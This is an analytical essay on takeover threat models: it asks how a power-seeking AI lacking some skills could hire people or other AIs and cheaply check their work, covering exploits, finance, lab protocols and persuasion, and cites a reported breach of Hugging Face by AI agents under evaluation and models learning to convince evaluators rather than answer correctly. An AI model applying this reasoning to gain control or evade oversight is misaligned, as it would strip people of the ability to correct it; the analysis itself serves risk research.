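# How cheaply could an AI seeking power check the work it delegates in cyber, finance, engineering, biology and persuasion?

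## Why an AI that lacks a skill needs to check other people's work

An AI takeover is an event in which an AI system gains control that humans can no longer take back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised some form of this worry long before today's AI systems existed. Experts still disagree about how likely a takeover is, partly because they disagree about whether AI systems would have the necessary skills. Taking control from people who object would require many different abilities, and AI systems are good at some things and oddly bad at others. A system that writes excellent software may be useless in a laboratory or very bad at judging how a committee will react, so sceptics can point to whichever ability is missing as a reason to doubt a takeover.

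People who lack a skill can often hire someone who has it. A restaurant owner, for example, can hire an electrician to wire the kitchen. An AI could try the same thing by paying people or using other AI systems. But hiring only helps a buyer who can tell whether the work was done properly, and that is hard to judge without the skill. So whether an AI that is strong in some domains and weak in others can successfully delegate the work it does badly depends on whether it can check the results.

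### Takeover and capability gaps

Governments and their advisers mostly speak of "loss of control", but they define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, applies the phrase to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, by the United Nations' panel of 40 scientists (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, so its definition includes losses of control that might last only a few hours.

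A takeover is worse, because an AI system holds the control and humans cannot get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of restoring it, even if people go on living, perhaps in comfort. The definition also covers a slow version, in which institutions hand over one decision after another until nobody can reverse the arrangement. The slow version doesn't require an AI that seeks power, so it doesn't require one that hires anyone. In a takeover, an AI acts to get control, and it may well need help.

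The UN panel wrote its brief after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what developers or users intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. A capability gap, a domain in which an AI cannot do the needed work itself, affects only the second condition. Anyone who asks whether such a gap would stop a takeover is assuming the other two conditions for the sake of argument.

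### Which skills a takeover might need

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. They call the list non-exhaustive, and they state plainly that experts do not agree on what combination or level would be enough. The seven are:

- agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating tasks, using tools
- deception
- theory of mind: inferring and predicting what people believe and why they act
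- situational awareness: an AI system's use of information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test
- oversight evasion
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself

An AI might have to buy work in five domains: cyber operations, finance, software and physical engineering, biology and laboratory work, and persuasion together with political strategy. Sorting the seven capabilities into these domains takes some judgement. Persuasion, deception and theory of mind all belong to the last. Oversight evasion is mostly a cyber matter, since it means getting round monitoring or switching it off, though lying can sometimes achieve the same thing. Replication spans three domains, because a copy needs a machine to run on, money to keep it running and software that works. Agentic capabilities and situational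 awareness belong to none of the five. The AI must have these itself, because an AI that could not plan, delegate or keep track of its own position could not hire anyone.

The list has no entry for biology or physical engineering. An older list, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), partly fills this gap. It names nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, political strategy, AI development and weapons acquisition, and the weapons entry covers biological weapons. Finance appears only under self-proliferation, where a model earns revenue and spends it on computing power. That seems about right, since a takeover would seldom need money for its own sake, but an AI that hires people has to pay them.

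In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts about AI whose definition included eight of the same nine capabilities (all but long-horizon planning). On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that such AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of takeover. Saeri and colleagues also caution that it summarises expert beliefs and is not a calibrated frequency.

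An AI that lacks a skill on one of these lists may still be able to get the work done. Shevlane and colleagues noted in passing that a user can sometimes supply a specific capability, or a model can outsource it to crowdworkers or to other AI systems. Their remark leaves open how the model would know whether the crowdworker had done the job.

An AI seeking power might not have the same weak spots as today's models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described AI performance as "jagged" because systems could answer expert-level science questions but stumbled when counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. They judged that AI agents could not yet sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require. Seven months later, the UN panel was analysing a real breach by AI agents. Weak spots change, so there is reason to study what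 an AI could do about a gap in any of the five domains, not only those where current models struggle.

### Client, supplier and returned work

The client is the party that delegates work, here the AI. The supplier is the person or AI that does the work, and the returned work is whatever the supplier hands back, such as a file, report, payment, object or plan. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that people can delegate to AIs, AIs to other AIs, and AIs to people, and that the literature has arguably focused most on people delegating to AIs.

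An AI with a job to do could do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, turn to another AI that has proved reliable, or try a stranger. If it lacks the skill, it can't do the job alone, and its own copies usually can't either, since they have the same gap. That leaves outsiders, who have their own aims and may withhold information or put their own interests first. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Plenty of bad work also comes from honest suppliers who think it is good.

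Some software agents already hire people, on a small scale. RentAHuman, a website that drew press attention in 2026 as a place where AI agents could do this, gives some idea of the checks such clients might use. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected the listings that searches returned on 31 May 2026, nearly all of them from that site, and had coders record what evidence each one asked for. Of the 779 that advertised a task for a worker, 57.8% asked for written confirmation, 37.1% for a photo and 30.9% for something that identified the worker. Listings with an "agent" or "bot" label were more likely than those with a "human" label to require action in the physical world (75.0% against 44.7%) and to ask for photos (56.9% against 35.1%).

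That comparison has serious limits. Users or platforms supply the labels, which do not show that an AI acted on its own. The 72 agent-or-bot listings came from only 20 display names, and YeckehZaare treats none of the individual differences as confirmed. The audit covers only what requesters asked for, not what workers sent or whether anybody looked at it. Even so, the most common requests are for rather weak evidence. A photo is decent proof that somebody delivered a parcel but poor proof that somebody translated a contract correctly.

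An AI client would have to devise its own checks, because no standard procedure exists. According to the survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), most of what looks like delegation from agents to people is closer to escalation, in which an agent asks a person to fill in missing information, approve an irreversible step or handle something physical. None of the protocols and systems it examined set out a general way to recruit people for arbitrary work, pay them and verify what they did.

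### Inspection and trial

A check is any procedure the client uses to decide whether to accept returned work. It can be an inspection, in which the client examines the work without using it, or a trial, in which the client uses the work and observes the result.

Suppose a woman who reads no Portuguese pays a stranger to translate a letter asking a landlord in Lisbon to return a deposit. She can check that the translation includes the sum, dates and names, and that it is roughly as long as the original. She would learn more by running it back into English through a translation program, and more still by asking a second translator, although she can't judge that translator's competence either. She could also test the letter by sending it, but then she couldn't take it back. If the money arrives, the letter worked, but if it doesn't, she has learned very little, because landlords ignore well-written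 letters too.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about boilers has had hers repaired. She can't judge the repair by looking at the new valve, but she can turn on the heating and see whether the house warms up within an hour. This test takes no skill, and it only shows that the boiler works now. The boiler could still fail in January or give off carbon monoxide, which she can't smell. She needs someone with an instrument to check for a leak.

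Inspection tends to require some of the skill the client lacks, while a trial often does not. This makes trials attractive, but only where the result comes quickly, the client can observe it, little besides the quality of the work could have produced it, and the client can withstand a failure. Tomašev and colleagues include two related properties among those that should govern how anyone delegates a task, verifiability (the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome) and reversibility (the degree to which someone can undo the effects). The letter is hard to verify and its effects are hard to undo. The boiler is easy to verify, as far as heat goes. Whether checking is generally easier than doing is a separate dispute, and so is how to estimate the cost of a check.

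### The AI as client

Most writing about checks covers the reverse case, in which humans delegate work to an AI. The fear is that people will accept work they should have refused. Research on scalable oversight, in which some AI systems help to supervise others, is one response to that fear.

The same logic applies when the client is an AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A human contractor whose pay depends on passing an AI's checks has the same incentive to get good at passing them.

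An AI client would have some advantages over a human one in checking work. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an AI that had only learned to imitate people could outdo them by, for example, running many instances in parallel and passing information between them at high bandwidth. When checking work, an AI client could use its speed and numbers to read every page of a report where a human manager samples ten. It could also order the same job from five suppliers and compare the results line by line. Because it would not get bored, it could run a tedious test on every case and repeat it the next week.

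All of this makes it easier to inspect anything that arrives as a file, but it doesn't supply the missing skill. If the client can't tell good Portuguese from bad, a thousand copies of it will mostly give the same opinion, so their agreement is weak evidence that the opinion is right.

An AI client's lack of a body makes some work harder to check. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pictures future AI as something like a remote worker that can converse, write code, make plans and use the internet, but cannot do work that depends on physical presence or personal relationships. If such a client hires a fitter to repair a radiator, it cannot feel whether the radiator is warm. It can ask the fitter for a photo or a temperature reading, but the fitter could fake either one. It can pay a second person to visit, but then it has to check that person's report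 too. Cameras, sensors and robots would reduce the problem where the client controls them.

A human householder can also rely on the register of licensed fitters, the guarantee and the small-claims court. An AI hiding its purposes could consult the register too, but it could hardly sue.

These strengths and weaknesses will matter more in some domains than in others, because the domains differ greatly in the kind of work returned and in what a client would have to find out before accepting it.

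| Domain | Returned work | What the client has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) | Whether the flaw is real and the code triggers it |
| Finance | A completed transfer | Whether the money has arrived and will stay |
| Software and physical engineering | A program or a machine part | Whether it does its job and goes on doing it |
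| Biology and laboratory work | A laboratory protocol (written instructions for a procedure) | Whether a laboratory that follows it gets the stated result |
| Persuasion and political strategy | A persuasive campaign or a political strategy | Whether people acted differently, and whether the work was the reason |

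## Is checking easier than doing?

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether checking work is easier than doing it, mostly because they want to know whether people could supervise AI systems that are better at research than they are. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, takes the optimistic view that "evaluation is easier than generation". John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks this is wrong as a general rule. They had humans delegating work in mind, but most of the arguments apply just as well to an AI delegating work.

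### The case that checking is easier

To solve a sudoku, you fill a nine-by-nine grid with the digits 1 to 9 so that no digit repeats in any row, column or three-by-three box. A hard one can take an hour. To check a finished grid, you look for repeated digits in each row, column and box, which a child who has never solved a sudoku could do in a few minutes.

Computer scientists make this contrast precise by measuring how quickly the work grows as a problem gets bigger. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution within that kind of limit. Sudokus on larger grids belong to NP, because checking a grid of N cells takes about 3N steps, one each for the row, column and box that every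 cell sits in. Every known method for solving them takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in the worst case. Nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, or that P and NP are different. Most computer scientists believe that they are different, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

Leike's slogan extends this intuition to ordinary work, where nobody can prove it. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Wei also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but learning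 whether it benefits people would take years.

Wei's main interest is in training AI. Systems learn by making many attempts at a task and getting a score for each, so he argues that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He gives five conditions for easy checking:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
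- Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank solutions, not only to pass or fail them.

If Wei is right, training would fill in the skills that are easy to check, so an AI's remaining capability gaps would tend to be in work that is hard to check, where hiring someone helps least. This problem is limited, though, because a client needs much less from a check than a training run does. A test that takes all night is far too slow for training on a million attempts but fast enough for deciding whether to pay one supplier. A client that only wants something that works also doesn't need a check that ranks the results, but it does need one that tracks quality, and most of the dispute is about that condition.

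Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Marking a competition maths problem is trivial with the answer key, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading code line by line. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that mathematicians already check AI-written proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and that programmers do something similar with automated tests. But whoever writes the tests has to know what the program should do in the awkward cases. A client without that skill would have to buy the tests as well, and would then need some reason to trust them.

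When a good check exists, the supplier hardly needs to be reliable. Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller hexagons. A client with such a check could buy a thousand attempts from mediocre suppliers and keep the best.

### The case that it is not

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objects that the argument from P and NP is close to circular. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so a difference between P and NP would show only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. In the comments, he makes the same objection to arguments from everyday experience. People mostly outsource jobs whose results they can judge, because those are the profitable ones to outsource,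 so their experience of successful hiring comes from a biased sample of jobs.

His counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program halts. Suppose a program H could always tell. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist. Hillel Wayne's newsletter *Computer Things* covers a broader result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs do. There can be no perfect bug finder, for example, although people can often settle specific cases with enough effort.

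This matters less than it seems to, because a client doesn't have to judge every program anyone could write. One commenter compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. You would need very fine instruments to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but you could just ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client could refuse any program it can't follow and ask for a simpler one. It would turn away some good work but avoid the cases that are impossible to judge. Wentworth replied that this only helps with suppliers who aren't trying to cheat, because a dishonest one will look for work that seems simple but isn't.

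Wentworth's other argument is about household goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which discusses his disagreement with fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he guesses that if he researched his keyboard, carpet, water bottle or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find flaws that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. The two men had argued at length about single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow cold air into the room but also push indoor air out through the hose, so warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Someone who stands in front of one and feels the cold will overrate it.

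Wentworth concludes that the client's own incompetence is a major bottleneck in delegation, but the evidence for this is rather thin. He concedes that testing the idea would take deep research into many unrelated products, and one commenter reported the opposite experience, mostly discovering good points he hadn't known about as he learned more about popular products. Even if Wentworth is right about the products in his house, they presumably still do their jobs. Clients who can't judge quality would likewise end up with things that work, but worse ones than they could have had.

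He also gives an example where one bad part ruins the whole product, so "works, but worse" is not a possible outcome. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If each part had a 99% chance of being good, the launch would have only about a 37% chance of succeeding. After a failure, the company might never find out whose part was bad, so it couldn't learn which worker to avoid.

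One commenter under the 2022 post gave the everyday example that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it. But the software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that AI can now generate a full paper in minutes, while each submission still takes hours to review. When doing a task gets faster, checking it can become the slower part even if the check itself stays the same.

### Existence claims and universal claims

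Some of the disagreement comes from people discussing different claims that the client might have to believe, so both sides can be right. A commenter under the 2022 post granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security flaw, but argued that it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it does. If the explanation is hard to follow, whoever found the flaw can attack the system and show the client the result. Wentworth traced the difficulty of checking to adversaries and to the requirement that a check work for every possible input.

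One example proves an existence claim, which is a claim that something happens in at least one case. A locksmith could prove "Someone can pick this lock" in a minute by picking it. "Nobody can pick this lock" is a universal claim, meaning a claim that something never happens, and examples can't prove it. If a hundred locksmiths try and fail, the claim becomes more believable, but the next locksmith may still succeed.

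An existence claim is easy to check only if the supplier provides the example. "This program halts" is an existence claim, because it means that the program stops at some step. A client could confirm it by running the program, but that might take a second or a million years. "This program halts within a thousand steps" is easy to check. Universal claims are manageable when they cover a short list. A correct sudoku has no repeated digit in any row, column or box, and there are only 27 of these to check.

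A universal claim, such as that a system has no flaws, is much harder to check when it comes from an adversary, because he can put a flaw anywhere and the client has to look everywhere. He has far less room to deceive when he claims that something exists and supplies an example, because the client can test the example. If he supplies a key that he says opens a door, the client can see whether it does. He could still fake a video of the door opening, so the client needs some way to see the test for itself.

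Claims that one thing caused another fit neither description, because checking them requires a comparison with something that nobody observed. If a shopkeeper pays for leaflets and sales go up, she has seen the sales but not what they would have been without the leaflets.

This suggests a rule: the form of the claim that a client has to believe predicts how much the check will cost.

| What the client has to believe | Example | What would settle it |
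|---|---|---|
| Something can happen, and here is a case | This key opens the back door | Trying the key |
| Something can happen, with no case given | There is a cheaper flight somewhere | Searching until one turns up |
| Nothing on a short list is wrong | All forty names have the right spelling | Reading the forty names |
| Something never happens, across an open-ended range of cases | Nobody can break into this house | Nothing, though failed attempts add confidence |
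| One thing caused another | The leaflets brought in customers | A comparison with what would have happened without them |

A single piece of work usually comes with several claims of different forms. Wei's layperson can confirm that the website loads and shows her photos, but she can't confirm that it never leaks her password. In Wentworth's similar case, a contractor sends him a large chunk of code, and he wants to know that it does what he wants and has no security holes. Tools can formally prove things about programs, but he says that stating what he wants precisely enough for them would take at least as much work as writing the code. Cunningham predicts that documents will soon come with a checklist of properties that AI models have verified, and his sample list includes "Central idea is novel". That is a universal claim about everything anyone has ever written, so it is probably one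 of the harder properties to verify.

A client can partly check a universal claim, such as that a piece of work has no flaws, by paying a second supplier to look for flaws and confirming each one he reports. Another commenter pointed out that the client could keep fixing flaws and asking for more without ever being able to conclude that none were left. The method also works only if the client can recognise a flaw when someone points it out. Wentworth doubted this, because juries hear two lawyers attack each other's arguments and still often get the answer wrong. He also argued that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that are hardest to recognise, so the lack of known examples proves little. His opponent replied that people can still look for flaws that take an hour, or a hundred hours, to recognise. He had looked at entries to a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking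 code, and found that laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. He hadn't found an attack that stayed hard to recognise, and said he would be interested to see one. Wentworth's point about unnoticed flaws is fair, but it could be used to dismiss almost any evidence against his view. The contest entries are still some evidence, though they come from a field where anyone can settle an argument by running the code.

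In practice clients rarely demand proof. Wentworth remarked that reviewing papers only seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that nobody would feel competent to do it if missing an error meant a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation only needs a reasonable chance of catching bad work. A reasonable chance is enough for most jobs, but not for the company with a hundred parts and one launch.

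Economists have drawn similar distinctions between goods. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't readily judge even afterwards. Car repairs are a standard example. If a garage replaces a gearbox and the car then runs well, the driver still doesn't know whether an oil change would have worked just as well, because she can't see what would have happened otherwise.

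The rule implies an order of difficulty across the five domains, though that order could be wrong. A working exploit should be the easiest to check, because the exploit itself proves that one exists. Persuasion should be the hardest, because it rests on a claim about causes. Finance, engineering and laboratory work should fall in between, because one success is easy to see but the client also has to rely on a claim about later occasions.

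### Checking without being able to do

If a client can do a job itself, it never has to put more effort into checking the work than the job would take, because it can discard work that is too hard to check and do the job instead. A client that lacks the skill to do the job doesn't have this option, so it can rely on checking only if the check doesn't require that skill.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), an MIT preprint, measured solving and checking separately in twelve AI models. Each model solved problems from scratch in one set of trials, and in another judged whether proposed answers to the same problems were valid. The score for judging is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid answers the model accepts and the share of invalid ones it rejects. A model that guesses or rejects everything scores 0.5.

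The clearest case of models checking answers they could rarely produce was a genetics puzzle. Each problem described three generations of a family and which members showed an inherited trait, and the model had to assign everyone a genotype (the pair of gene versions a person carries) that fitted the facts. The twelve models produced a valid answer only 5% to 17% of the time, but scored between 0.53 and 1.00 when judging other answers. Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's models, produced a valid answer 16% of the time and scored 1.00 as a judge. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was the worst at producing answers, at 5%, and still scored 0.78 as a judge. However, the smaller Gemma-4-E4B was the best at producing answers, at 17%, and the worst at judging them, at 0.53.

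The puzzle's structure explains much of this. To check an answer, the model goes through the family one person at a time and tests whether each genotype fits that person's trait and could have come from the parents. Each step is easy, and the list is short. To produce an answer, the model has to choose genotypes that all fit together. Kawada and Kellis found something similar with logic puzzles that required finding values to satisfy a long list of conditions. Most of the models were at chance when they had to give a one-word verdict on a whole proposed solution, but eleven of the twelve scored between 0.67 and 1.00 on individual conditions.

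On other tasks, checking was as hard as doing, or harder. In one, the model had to work out the current in every branch of an electrical circuit, and the only full check was to derive the currents again. Eleven models could solve at most 14% of these problems, and as judges they accepted the correct answer no more than 30% of the time. They redid the calculation, got it wrong, and rejected correct answers. On a problem about quantum states, most of the models could neither produce answers nor judge them. Being able to do a task also didn't guarantee being able to check it. On a calculation from quantum mechanics, Gemma-4-E4B got 99.5% of the answers right but scored 0.50 as a judge, no better than chance.

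One of the paper's examples is weaker than it sounds. The models found the right stretch in a DNA sequence puzzle at most 2% of the time, but Kawada and Kellis write that five of them could tell valid answers from invalid ones. They seem to have counted any model that accepted at least 30% of the correct answers and rejected at least 30% of the wrong ones, a standard that random guessing would meet. The average of the two rates is 0.45 to 0.53 for four of the five models, where chance would give 0.5, and 0.64 for Gemma-4-31B.

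A sound verdict also doesn't help a client that ignores it. When Kawada and Kellis gave the models the logic puzzles to solve and included a wrong answer in the prompt, the models returned that answer 93% to 100% of the time, even when they had rejected it as judges. A client could probably reduce this problem by running the check as a separate step and letting ordinary software act on the verdict. The models' tendency to accept their own mistakes would be harder to remove. In arithmetic, Gemma-4-31B adopted a wrong answer 65% of the time when it was the error the model itself tended to make, against 6% for comparable wrong answers. An AI whose suppliers think the way it does is likely to miss the errors they share.

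All twelve models were fairly small, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and none was close to the best systems of 2026. The problems were artificial and had exact answers, and nobody was trying to cheat. The DNA puzzle was the closest to checking a dishonest supplier's work, because some of its wrong answers passed every quick test and failed only when the checker read the whole stretch. Most of the models did no better than chance on this puzzle.

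## How to price a check

The form of a claim suggests which checks will be expensive, but an analyst needs numbers to compare the cost of checking an exploit with that of checking a political strategy. The simplest is the checking ratio, the cost of checking a piece of work divided by the cost of doing it. If a $100 job costs $5 to check, the ratio is 0.05. A low ratio can mislead, because a cheap check that passes bad work may cost more in the end than an expensive one that catches it. The analyst also needs to know how often the check is wrong, how long the client waits for it, and what the client risks by running it.

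### The procedure

Suppose an AI client that copes badly with spoken Welsh pays a freelancer $100 to transcribe an hour-long interview. To price the check, an analyst would go through these steps in order:

1. Name the returned work. Here it is a text file.
2. State the claim the client has to believe. Here it is that the file records what the speakers said, without serious errors. This is a universal claim, but it covers only one hour of speech.
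3. Name the cheapest check that tests that claim. A spellchecker would cost almost nothing, but it would also pass an hour of fluent, invented Welsh. A better check is to pay a Welsh speaker to compare five minutes of the recording with the transcript.
4. Estimate what the check costs in money, feedback delay, expertise and exposure. Feedback delay is the time between receiving work and learning whether it was good. Exposure is the risk that the check reveals the project or does something the client can't undo. The Welsh speaker might charge $5 and reply within a day. She needs to understand Welsh but not to type quickly, and she hears only five minutes of the interview.
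5. Estimate both error rates. False acceptance means passing bad work. If the freelancer garbled one ten-minute passage, a random five-minute sample would miss it about three times in four. False rejection means refusing good work, which could happen here if the reviewer took a dialect word for a mistake.
6. Ask whether the supplier can tailor the work to pass the check. If the client always samples the opening, the freelancer can transcribe the opening carefully and guess the rest. Choosing the five minutes at random after delivery prevents this.

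The error rates are usually the hardest thing to estimate. The client can plant transcripts it knows are bad and count how many the reviewer accepts, but it needs a lot of them. If the reviewer rejects all of ten bad transcripts, the client can be 95% confident only that the false acceptance rate is below 26%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the client would need about 300 bad transcripts and no misses. Planted transcripts also don't show how often the reviewer would accept bad work from a dishonest supplier, who will choose errors he expects the reviewer to miss.

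Exposure is hard to put in dollars because discovery could end the whole project, so keeping it as a separate probability is clearer. The client also runs this risk on work it tries and rejects. If each trial has a 1% chance of revealing the project and the client tries three or four items for each one it accepts, the risk per accepted item is about 3% or 4%.

### The cost of an accepted item

Let p be the share of returned work that is good, D the price of one item, V the cost of checking it, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. The client accepts an item either because it is good and passes, or because it is bad and passes anyway. The acceptance rate is therefore:

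A = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Each attempt costs D + V, and the client needs 1/A attempts on average to get one acceptance. This gives two more formulas:

- cost per accepted item = (D + V)/A
- bad share of accepted items = (1 − p)a/A

Suppose 30% of transcripts are good, so p = 0.3, with D = $100, V = $5 and b = 0.05. With a careful reviewer who passes 1% of bad transcripts, A is 0.285 + 0.007 = 0.292. Each accepted transcript then costs about $360, and 2.4% of accepted transcripts are bad. With a careless reviewer who passes 30% of bad transcripts, A rises to 0.495 and the cost per accepted transcript falls to about $212, but 42% of accepted transcripts are bad.

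The careless reviewer looks cheaper because the client is counting bad transcripts as purchases. The cost per good accepted transcript is (D + V)/(p(1 − b)), or about $368, with either reviewer. The reviewers differ only in how many bad transcripts they let through, which matters only if bad transcripts do harm. Suppose each bad transcript the client accepts causes a loss of $1,000. The careful reviewer then saves about $203 per transcript reviewed, so the client should be willing to pay her up to about $208 instead of $5. When mistakes are expensive, a check can be worth buying even if it costs more than the work itself.

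False rejection can be just as expensive. On the circuit problems, the small AI models accepted only 30% of good work. A client that strict would pay about $1,080 per accepted item in the transcript example if it also passed 1% of bad work, because it would reject most of the good work it had paid for.

Payment terms change these figures a lot. If the client pays only for work it accepts, the cost per accepted item is D + V/A, which is about $117 with the careful reviewer. Suppliers may refuse such terms from a stranger, or charge more to cover the risk of an unfair rejection. A client can raise the share of good work by going back to suppliers whose work has passed, but a check known to be careless will attract suppliers who do careless work.

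These formulas treat each item separately, so they understate the danger in a plan like the hundred-part launch, where one bad item ruins the rest.

### Review time across occupations

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which compares AI models with professionals on realistic work tasks, gives a rough idea of the checking ratio in ordinary office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 220 tasks in 44 occupations, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version, a ratio of 0.27. At median wages, the review cost $86 and the work $361, a ratio of 0.24.

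This figure is a useful starting point, but it has limits. The professionals who submitted the tasks reported their own working times, although other experts reviewed them. The review times come from graders who were ranking two or more pieces of work, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to accept one. The tasks were well specified and done on a computer, so the figure doesn't cover laboratory or manual work. An average over 44 occupations can also hide large differences between them.

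For a client with a capability gap, the bigger problem is that the reviewers were experts in the occupation. A client that can't do the work would have to pay for 109 minutes of an expert's time, and the verdict would still be unreliable. Two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When other experts looked again at GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, about 23% of their ratings preferred the GPT-5 version. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, since graders also considered style and formatting.

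Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how long an expert would take if she kept asking a model for new versions until she got a good one. They divide the time for one attempt and one review by the model's win rate, which equals (D + V)/A for a check that never makes mistakes. GPT-5 needed under five minutes per attempt and beat the human's work 39% of the time, so the expert would spend about 290 minutes, compared with 404 if she did the task herself. GPT-4o, an older model, won only 12.5% of the time, so she would spend almost 900 minutes, nearly all of it reviewing. She would be better off doing the task herself, but a client that can't do it might reasonably pay for the 900 minutes.

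The checking ratio also depends on who does the work. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, estimated that having an AI agent fact-check an article cost over 20 cents, mostly for web searches. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, so the ratio was above 100, even though 20 cents is very little money. If a journalist were paid $50 to write the same article, the ratio would fall to about 0.004, but the check would cost the same. An analyst should therefore report the cost of a check alongside the ratio.

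### Feedback delay and expertise

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a formula for the cost of verifying a task:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

They considered human experts checking AI agents, but an AI client that hires an expert pays for the same things. The delay before the result is known ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment.

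We multiply the wage by the whole delay, even though nobody spends years examining an investment. Catalini and colleagues argue that an expert who approves something is responsible for it until the truth comes out, so the client is also paying her to carry a risk. An AI client that hides its purposes can't easily make anyone else carry that risk, so it bears the risk itself. How much it stands to lose depends on what it does while it waits. If it can leave the work unused, it loses little except time, even over a long delay. If it orders one item a day and learns after ninety days that the supplier is incompetent, it has ninety bad items, and it may have built other things that depend on them.

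Experience reduces the cost of a check because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it. A surveyor may see years in advance that a wall will crack. But experienced people also charge more. If one expert judges twice as fast as another and charges three times as much, her check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect higher fees to outweigh faster judgement at the frontier of difficult fields, where few people are qualified to check the work. The formula is a theoretical simplification that they don't estimate from data, and doubling the delay may not exactly double the cost. Still, it gives a reason to expect expensive checks where the delay is long and qualified judges are scarce.

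They also warn that work with long delays is "dangerously easy to fake". A supplier can produce good early signs, such as strong quarterly figures or a convincing presentation, long before anyone can see the result. A client that pays based on those signs gets feedback sooner, but it is no longer checking the result itself.

Written work takes effort to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) lists what a reader must do to assess a scientific paper's claims: find the main ones, locate the evidence for each, work out unstated assumptions, check that the evidence supports the claims, and judge the methods. Prose hides most of the links between claims, evidence and assumptions, so every new reader has to reconstruct them. Ma proposes that researchers also publish a map of these links, which readers could check piece by piece. This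 is a position paper with a prototype, so the savings are still hypothetical. A client could ask its suppliers for a similar map, which would make honest work cheaper to check. It would help less against a dishonest supplier, who could include evidence that doesn't exist.

### When checking stops paying

A client also has to decide how long to spend on each check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s.

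In the model, each draft is wrong with probability q, which is 1 − p in the earlier notation. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

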